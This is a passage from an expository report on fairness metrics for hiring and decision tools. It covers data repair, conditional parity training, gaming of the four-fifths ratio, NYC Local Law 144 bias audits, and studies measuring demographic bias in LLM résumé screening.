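Conditional statistical parity reduces performance only slightly, partly because of the choice of L, the set of inputs counted as legitimate. If L included every input, the requirement would not reduce performance at all.

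These are also the effects of requiring exact equality, and they would be much smaller with a tolerance. The detention rates imply that about 54 percent of the defendants were black. To raise the release ratio from 0.73 to 0.8 while still detaining 30 percent overall, a court would have to swap about 16 defendants per 1,000, compared with about 51 for exact equality. It would start with the defendants closest to the cut-off, because swapping them hardly changes the risk, so violent crime should increase by less than 3 percent.

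The estimates count only the immediate effects of detention. They also use arrests to measure crime, so any racial bias in arrests would make the estimates overstate the harm of requiring parity.

### Repairing the data to reach 0.8

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, Feldman and colleagues tested the data instead of the classifier. If an applicant's group cannot be predicted from their record, no classifier that uses the record can select the groups at very different rates. They therefore trained a program to guess each person's group from the other columns and measured its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on the two groups, which is 50 percent for random guessing.

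How badly the program has to guess follows from the threshold of 0.8. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the lower group and 1.25β of the higher one, for a ratio of exactly 0.8. Anyone could use it to guess groups, by guessing "higher" for the people it selects and "lower" for everyone else. These guesses are wrong for β of the lower group and 1 − 1.25β of the higher group, and the average is

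1/2 − β/8.

For a given β, a classifier with a ratio below 0.8 gives guesses with a balanced error rate below 1/2 − β/8. So if even the best possible program has an error rate above this limit, no classifier with that β can fail the test. In the certificate example, β is 0.234 and the limit is 47.1 percent. The tool's own decisions, used as guesses, have a balanced error rate of 44.7 percent, which is below the limit, so the data can't pass.

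The limit gets closer to 50 percent as β falls, which makes the method nearly useless for very selective tools. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a classifier can violate any ratio threshold and still have a balanced error rate as close to 50 percent as you like. For example, a tool that picks 1 percent of one group and nobody from the other has a ratio of zero, but guessing people's group from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.5 percent.

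When data fail the test, the method repairs them one numerical column at a time. It finds each person's rank within their group and replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625.

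The repair preserves the order within each group and does not change the outcomes that the classifier learns to predict. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of summaries of such methods, wrongly describes the version in the AI Fairness 360 toolkit as changing the outcomes. Repairing the columns separately can still leave the groups with different relationships between columns. For example, two groups might end up with the same distribution of test scores and the same distribution of experience, while high scores and long experience go together more often in one of them.

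A partial repair moves each value only some of the way. Feldman and colleagues tried different amounts of repair on the German and Adult data and on the exam results of 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case. The ratio started below 0.8 on all three datasets, and repair raised it above 0.8 on each. Some repairs overshot, with ratios above 1. They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people with good outcomes and the accuracy on people with bad outcomes. A full repair reduced it from about 74 to 72 percent on the Adult data, where the groups were men and women. On the German data, where they split people by age at 25, it fell from about 72 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

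*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) reports the smallest repairs that bring the ratio to 0.8 after allowing for sampling error. For a logistic regression with gender as the protected attribute, moving every value 55 percent of the way to full repair was enough, with an error rate of 21.4 percent. Fully repairing a random 30 percent of the records also worked, with an error rate of 20.7 percent.

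More recent methods can include the ratio in training. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* makes the 0.8 condition a constraint on the model as it learns. Selection rates jump whenever someone crosses the cut-off, and standard training methods can't handle jumps, so the constraint uses a smooth approximation.

### Training for parity within strata

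All of these repairs aim at overall parity, which a model can reach while falling far short of parity within strata. Kamiran and co-authors proposed an early remedy, "local massaging", which changes the decisions within each stratum until the groups' rates match, without changing how many people in the stratum succeed. A developer could also train a separate model for each stratum, but these models run short of data when L has many values. A single model with L as its only input satisfies the criterion exactly but usually predicts badly.

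Xu and colleagues designed a method for many strata that trains two programs against each other. The first turns each person's record into a set of numbers and predicts the outcome from them. The second predicts the person's group from those numbers and L. The first is penalized to the extent that the numbers make the second's predictions better than L alone would. Developers can adjust the size of the penalty to trade accuracy against parity.

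They compared the new method with an earlier one of the same type, which they had adapted to conditional parity. L was the degree of the criminal charge (two values) in the COMPAS data, education (seven values) in a Dutch census, and occupation (14 values) in the Adult data. The new method gave better trade-offs on the COMPAS data. On the other two datasets, it reached smaller gaps than the earlier method could, especially with 14 strata.

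Accuracy fell only modestly, with all the plotted results on the Adult data between about 82 and 85 percent. But only a quarter of the people in those data earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right 75 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues also measured the average gap between men and women across occupations, not the ratio, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the models would pass the ratio test at 0.8.

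Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, found a flaw in Xu and colleagues' penalty. It measures how much the model's output reveals about group membership, which is related to the gap in selection rates but isn't the same thing. For a yes-or-no output in a single stratum, their formula for the penalty simplifies to

g(1 − g) × the gap between the groups' rates,

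where g is one group's share of the stratum. A gap of 20 points therefore costs the model 0.05 if the groups are equally large, but less than 0.01 if one of them makes up 5 percent of the stratum. Training then tolerates larger gaps when one group is small, which is the same weakness that conditional demographic disparity has. (Ghassemi and colleagues also object that the penalty depends on which group has the label 1, but swapping the labels leaves this formula unchanged.)

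Their own methods penalise the disparity directly. In each stratum, they calculate the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's. It covers the whole distribution of scores, so parity doesn't depend on where the employer puts the cut-off. One method, FairLeap, averages the distances across strata. The other, FairBiT, solves a single matching problem across all the strata, with a penalty large enough to all but rule out moving a person to another stratum.

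Ghassemi and colleagues tested both on four datasets (Adult, drug use, law school grades and local crime rates), with ten runs for every setting. Their methods generally predicted better than the alternatives at a given level of disparity. Feldman and colleagues' repair predicted as well as an unconstrained model but failed to produce conditional parity. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because they were scored on the same disparities they were trained to reduce. Like Xu and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues did not report impact ratios.

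*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) connects conditional parity to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Once a developer fixes a causal model, counterfactual fairness becomes a form of conditional parity, and the developer can enforce it by correcting the predictions of a trained model. This form is stricter than statistical parity, though conditional parity in general need not be.

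Measuring the criterion is still difficult when L is continuous, such as a salary. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that any good test of ordinary independence will do when L has a few discrete strata. When L is continuous, the tester has to estimate how the decision and group membership each vary with L, and errors in those estimates can make the test unreliable. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) offers a test that tolerates such errors better. It bets repeatedly against independence as data arrive, and large winnings count as evidence of a disparity. In experiments that included real fairness tasks, it raised far fewer false alarms than earlier sequential tests.

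A model can also select groups at equal rates while reaching its decisions differently for each group. In a chapter of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Mougan, State and colleagues argue that statistical parity measures equal outcomes rather than equal treatment. They propose comparing how much each input contributes to the predictions for different groups. This comparison would reveal a model that relied on test scores for men and postcodes for women, even if it selected both at the same rate.

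### What happens when the test becomes a target

Raghavan and Kim argue that a ratio meant for reviewing past decisions changes its meaning when a developer trains a model to reach it. The developer then looks for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8, rather than the most accurate model overall. A good ratio is then weak evidence that the process is fair, because the developer would have obtained it whether or not the process was fair.

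One problem is that the ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that picks people at random passes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would do it well. A perfectly accurate model picks those 80 people, so the ratio is 0.6. If the model still picks 50 people from group A, it has to pick 40 from group B to reach the 0.8 needed to pass.

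| Whom the model picks from group B | Suitable people among them | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 suitable people | 30 of 30 | 0.60 |
| The 30 suitable people and 10 others | 30 of 40 | 0.80 |
| 40 people at random | About 12 of 40 | 0.80 |
| 40 unsuitable people | 0 of 40 | 0.80 |

The last three versions have the same ratio, although the last two are much worse for the employer and for the 30 people in group B who deserved an interview. The model could also pass by cutting group A's places to 37, which raises the ratio to 0.81 without helping anyone in group B. Conditioning doesn't solve this, because if all 200 applicants hold the same certificate, they form a single stratum and the table stays the same.

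With a well-informed model, the second row would be the best choice, since it loses the least accuracy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that the best rule under statistical parity picks the most promising members of each group. It finds that under a rival criterion, which requires the people selected from each group to be equally likely to succeed, the best rule may instead pick the least promising members of one group, to lower that group's success rate to the other's.

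Real models rarely have such good information. A developer may have little data on group B, or may keep group membership out of the model for legal reasons. The model can then raise group B's rate only by giving higher scores for traits more common in group B, whether or not they matter for the job. Some of the 30 suitable people may lose their places to others who have those traits. If the employer hires the people in the third row and most of them struggle, it may also wrongly conclude that group B's members are bad at the job, which can do lasting damage.

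Raghavan and Kim also point out that the ratio depends on both the model and the dataset. A court examines the people who actually applied, but a developer has to guess who will apply. A model that reaches parity in New York may not reach it in Atlanta. A developer who wants to pass can add well-qualified members of group B to the test data, or use a dataset too small for any gap to be significant. A developer can also pick a cut-off at which the selection rates match, even if the model's ranking strongly favours group A and a recruiter later works down that ranking from the top.

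Automatic training removes a step that used to involve judgement. An industrial psychologist who finds a low ratio will normally examine the test, consider alternatives and weigh the ratio against how well each one predicts performance. An optimiser returns a model that meets the target, and the developer may never learn how much predictive accuracy was lost or that the model relies heavily on, for example, where candidates went to college.

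Raghavan and Kim don't want to abandon the ratio. It doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, which is an advantage when those records are biased. In the example, "suitable" might mean that similar workers got good ratings from their managers. If the managers underrated group B, more than 30 of its applicants may be suitable, and a model that matches the ratings perfectly will repeat the managers' mistake. Feldman and colleagues similarly argue that lower accuracy can be desirable if the original accuracy came from predicting discriminatory decisions.

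They propose reporting the ratio together with the model's accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score do equally well in every group. A developer can calculate these measures before release because the training data include outcomes. The measures would immediately expose the problems in the third and fourth rows of the table. But they all depend on the recorded outcomes, so they can't detect the managers' bias, and Raghavan and Kim think that passing such an audit should not protect a company from later lawsuits.

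### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Parity sometimes requires almost no loss of accuracy, which is the strongest reply to the accuracy objection. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, a situation known as model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), which can be equally accurate but reach their predictions in entirely different ways. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that some of these models will have less disparate impact than others, so a company may be able to reduce a disparity without giving up accuracy.

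This fits the last step of a disparate-impact case, the search for a less harmful alternative. It is also a better use of the ratio in development, because the developer chooses among models that are already good enough, which excludes any model that picks people at random.

Sceptics object that such a search might never end, since another attempt could always turn up a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much further searching would help, so that a company can show it has searched enough.

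A long search also increases the risk of finding a model that appears to pass only because of sampling error. Suppose a model's true ratio is 0.75 and the test data are about as informative as the full set of applicants in the certificate example. The model has roughly a one in four chance of an observed ratio of 0.8 or more. If a developer tries five such models and their sampling errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears to pass is about 75 percent. Models tested on the same applicants tend to have correlated errors, so the real chance is lower, but the developer should still check the selected model on new data.

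Finding an alternative is harder for people outside the company. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward methods require either the trained model or a large part of its training data. Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists, but a rejected applicant normally has neither the model nor the data.

### Group membership and the law

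Nearly every method here uses group membership somewhere, and the legal risk depends on where. Group-specific cut-offs carry the most risk in hiring, because Title VII forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. Feldman and colleagues' repair is similar, since a single cut-off of 625 on the repaired scores is equivalent to cut-offs of 750 for women and 500 for men on the original scores. They acknowledge that New Haven lost *Ricci* because of what it did to avoid a disparate impact, and that any repair has to deal with this circularity.

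Other methods use group membership only during training, so applicants with identical records get identical decisions from the finished model. FairBiT and FairLeap can work this way. Ghassemi and colleagues suggest that a separate team could hold the group data and send the developers only the corrections that training needs. Some banks already keep such data away from the people who build their models. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' result implies that a model without group-specific cut-offs will usually be less accurate at the same level of parity.

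It is unsettled whether this satisfies the law. Raghavan and Kim report that some scholars think it avoids the legal problem, but that these methods were not yet widely used in practice by 2024. In its 2026 opinion, the Justice Department objects to employers basing decisions on race to escape liability. Training a model until its racial ratio reaches 0.8 looks a lot like that, so the opinion probably makes employers more cautious. Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models seems easier to defend, because the employer can justify the chosen model by its accuracy alone. But the developer still has to know the applicants' groups to tell which model is fairer.

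## Audits of hiring tools in use

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish impact ratios for some of the software they use for hiring or promotion decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to test each of these tools for disparate impact by race and sex. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must post a summary on its website. These summaries give the results of parity tests on real applicants instead of research datasets.

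### How the city calculates the ratio

The law covers software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For a tool that picks candidates, a full audit contains 23 impact ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two). Each ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate.

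*The Rules of the City of New York* includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84. Among the combinations of sex and race, the tool picked 7 of 17 Native American women and 52.2 percent of white men, for a ratio of 0.79. An auditor may leave out that ratio because the category has less than 2 percent of the people in the data. The summary must still give the category's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio. The ratio means little for a group of 17, since one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

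When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts a score above the median of the whole sample as a favourable decision. In the city's second example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the Asian women, 25 percent score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, so the ratio is 0.33. The city prints this figure without comment because its rules set no pass mark, and an employer with this ratio complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the number.

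The median is a convenient cut-off for auditors, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with averages of 50 and 48 and a standard deviation of 10. The median is 49, and 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above it, for a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, the rates are 6.7 and 4.5 percent and the ratio is 0.67. Some auditors use the tool's own categories instead of the median. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025) counts candidates at or above the 46th percentile as selected because the tool labels them "Recommended", but this group is still much larger than a shortlist.

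The auditor must normally use historical data, which the rules define as data from actual use of the tool. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) allows the data to come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rules don't define, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that an auditor may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if the summary discloses the exclusion.

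### How many employers publish

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers the ones it has. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. In ION Analytics's *NYC AI Audit Law*, lawyers said that some clients had set their audits aside after the final rules changed a definition. These clients reasoned that people still made enough of the decision for the law not to apply. Two employers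 can therefore use the same software on similar applicants when only one has to publish anything. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers stopped using the tools altogether.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has done little to find out who is covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and most of the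 calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found hardly any problems, but the Comptroller found 17 potential violations among them, involving matters such as audit quality, the auditors' independence and the data they used.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. It declined to investigate all 17 potential violations or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The reliance on complaints remains the largest gap, because applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists.

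Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

### What the published ratios show

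Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results can be consistent because an audit with many ratios has many chances to include a low one. If every audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of the audits would contain at least one ratio that low.

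All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' sample came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. These comparisons involve smaller groups, so chance has more effect on the ratios. The law doesn't require a significance test, so a reader often can't tell whether a low ratio reflects a real disparity or chance in a small sample.

Some of the high ratios are also unreliable. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the denominator should be the highest rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every other group's ratio. About 16 percent of the audit reports used test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would give all large groups nearly equal rates whatever the tool did.

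### Recomputing a ratio from the PwC audit

PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) gives enough detail to check. The accounting firm's auditor used applications from June 2025 to April 2026:

| | Applications | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 3,410 | 86.2% | 1.00 |
| White | 24,464 | 21,081 | 86.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 6,550 | 5,450 | 83.2% | 0.97 |
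| Hispanic | 6,674 | 5,357 | 80.3% | 0.93 |
| Asian | 41,715 | 29,312 | 70.3% | 0.81 |

The ratio for Asian applicants is (29,312/41,715)/(3,410/3,955), or 0.815, which agrees with the published figure. Its 95 percent interval runs from just above 0.80 to roughly 0.83, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. Sampling error can rarely be discounted when a ratio is this close to the threshold.

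Asian applicants were more than twice as likely to be rejected as applicants in the group with the highest pass rate (29.7 percent compared with 13.8 percent), and the ratio test allows this difference when its tolerance is 0.2. If Asian applicants had passed at that group's rate, about 6,650 more of them would have passed.

It is less clear what the ratio measures. PwC had not yet started using the tool, so its auditor relied on the firm's past applications and a record of whether each one "passed". PwC doesn't explain whether the auditor ran the new tool on those applications or used the earlier process's results. If the auditor used the earlier results, the table doesn't measure how the tool treats applicants.

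The table also combines all of PwC's jobs and ignores qualifications. If Asian applicants applied more often for the most competitive jobs, their ratio within each job could be close to 1. If they were better qualified than other applicants, a comparison of equally qualified people would give a ratio below 0.81. The city asks auditors to measure only statistical parity, so they can comply without collecting the data needed to check either possibility.

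### Pooled employers and missing people

Many employers post an audit that the vendor commissioned. The trading firm Jump Trading, for example, posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit for Eightfold AI, whose software scores how well candidates match a job. Morgan Stanley uses the same software but published an audit of its own use. Applicants can learn little about any one employer from a pooled audit, because each employer attracts different people and chooses its own cut-off. A good overall ratio can also hide a bad one at a single firm, just as it can hide a bad one in a single stratum.

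Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives the latest results for this software. The lowest ratio is 0.94 for race and 0.88 for race and sex combined, both above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But these ratios cover only people who stated their race or sex. Race is known for 15.5 million candidate records and unknown for 85.6 million, or 85 percent of the total.

Gerchick and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much the missing people could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s succeeded, and x people are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

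s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

The lower limit assumes that all the people whose group is unknown belong to the group in question and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and succeeded. For Asian candidates in the Eightfold audit, the limits are 3 and 98 percent. Neither limit is realistic, since the 85.6 million unknown candidates are not all Asian, but the wide range shows that the audit's precision comes entirely from assuming that the unknown candidates resemble the rest.

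Across the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent. The true figure depends on who declines to state their group, and people who expect discrimination may be especially likely to decline.

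Eightfold's audit also counts scores "at or above" the median, while the city's rule counts only scores above it. The tool gives scores in half-star steps, so many candidates can tie at the median. The published rates for Asian and Hispanic candidates are 63.0 and 67.2 percent, a ratio of 0.94. If a quarter of each group scored exactly the median, the rates under the city's definition would be 38.0 and 42.2 percent, a ratio of 0.90.

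No audit of this kind can include people who never applied, so an employer that discourages one group from applying can still have a ratio of 1.

### Why an employer might withhold a bad ratio

Wright and colleagues think that selective publication may explain why so few of the ratios they found were low. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a disparate-impact claim, and it can be sued over the figure even though it had to disclose it. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost much more. Federal agencies have since abandoned disparate-impact enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still use the published ratios.

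There is some direct evidence that employers make this calculation. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

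Even modest selection could make the published record misleading. For example, if 40 of 100 employers have a ratio below 0.8, and only two of them publish while half of the other 60 do, 94 percent of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. This would make it much harder to hide a bad result, though an employer could still claim that its tool wasn't covered.

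### The pymetrics guarantee

An auditor with access to a vendor's code can check things that a table of ratios can't show. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates with short computer games. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics had some of the employer's successful workers play the games and then looked for candidates who played similarly. It tested each model before release on people whose race and sex it knew, and promised that every released model would satisfy the four-fifths rule on that test.

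The auditors, from Northeastern University, read pymetrics' source code and ran it on real and artificial data. They checked whether the software calculated the ratios correctly, whether models used race or sex as inputs, and whether an employee could bypass the test by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that pymetrics did what it promised. The company used demographic data to test its models but not to make predictions about candidates.

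The audit's independence is open to question because pymetrics paid for it and employed four of the paper's eight authors, although the university researchers had secured the right to publish whatever they found. The auditors did not examine whether people who do well at the games do well at the job. The guarantee also applied to a test group that pymetrics had assembled, so a model could pass there and fail among an employer's actual applicants. The audit is good evidence that a vendor can reliably build the four-fifths rule into its software, but much weaker evidence that the resulting decisions were fair, for the reasons Raghavan and Kim give against treating the ratio as a target.

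### Language models and matched résumés

Employers now also use large language models to read résumés. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) covers one such product, Gem's AI Ranking, which scores résumés against criteria that a recruiter sets. The audit again used the median as its cut-off, although recruiters see a ranked list and may look only at the top.

Researchers usually test language models by changing only the name on a résumé, so that it suggests a different race or sex, and comparing the model's outputs. Since everything else stays the same, qualifications can't explain a difference. This comes close to testing conditional statistical parity with L as the whole résumé apart from the name. The test would be vacuous if L included every input, but L leaves out the name, which the model also receives. However, researchers mostly report averages over many résumés,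 in which disparities in opposite directions can cancel out.

*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (David Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models on pairs of candidates, one with a male name and one with a female name, for jobs in 70 professions. The models chose one candidate from each pair, then chose again with the names swapped. They chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time and the man 43.1 percent, for an impact ratio of 0.76. But a forced choice magnifies small preferences. A model that ignored the names in 86 percent of pairs and always chose the woman in the other 14 percent would produce almost the same result. When the models rated résumés one at a time, they scored women only slightly higher.

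*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men got lower ones. At a plausible hiring cut-off, the chance of being hired differed by one to three percentage points. A three-point gap gives a ratio of 0.94 if the higher rate is 50 percent, but 0.70 if it is 10 percent, so the same model could pass the four-fifths rule at one employer and fail it at a more selective one.

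The direction of the bias varies with the model and the task. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description mostly favoured white and male names. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that chat models favoured Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. Instructions against bias that had seemed to work in simpler prompts failed in these. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so an employer would need to test its current model with its own prompts.

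In a matched test, everything else on the résumé also counts as a legitimate factor. A model that marks men and women down equally for a career break passes, even if far more women have taken one. An employer could get a perfect score just by removing names from the model's input, and its overall impact ratio might hardly change.
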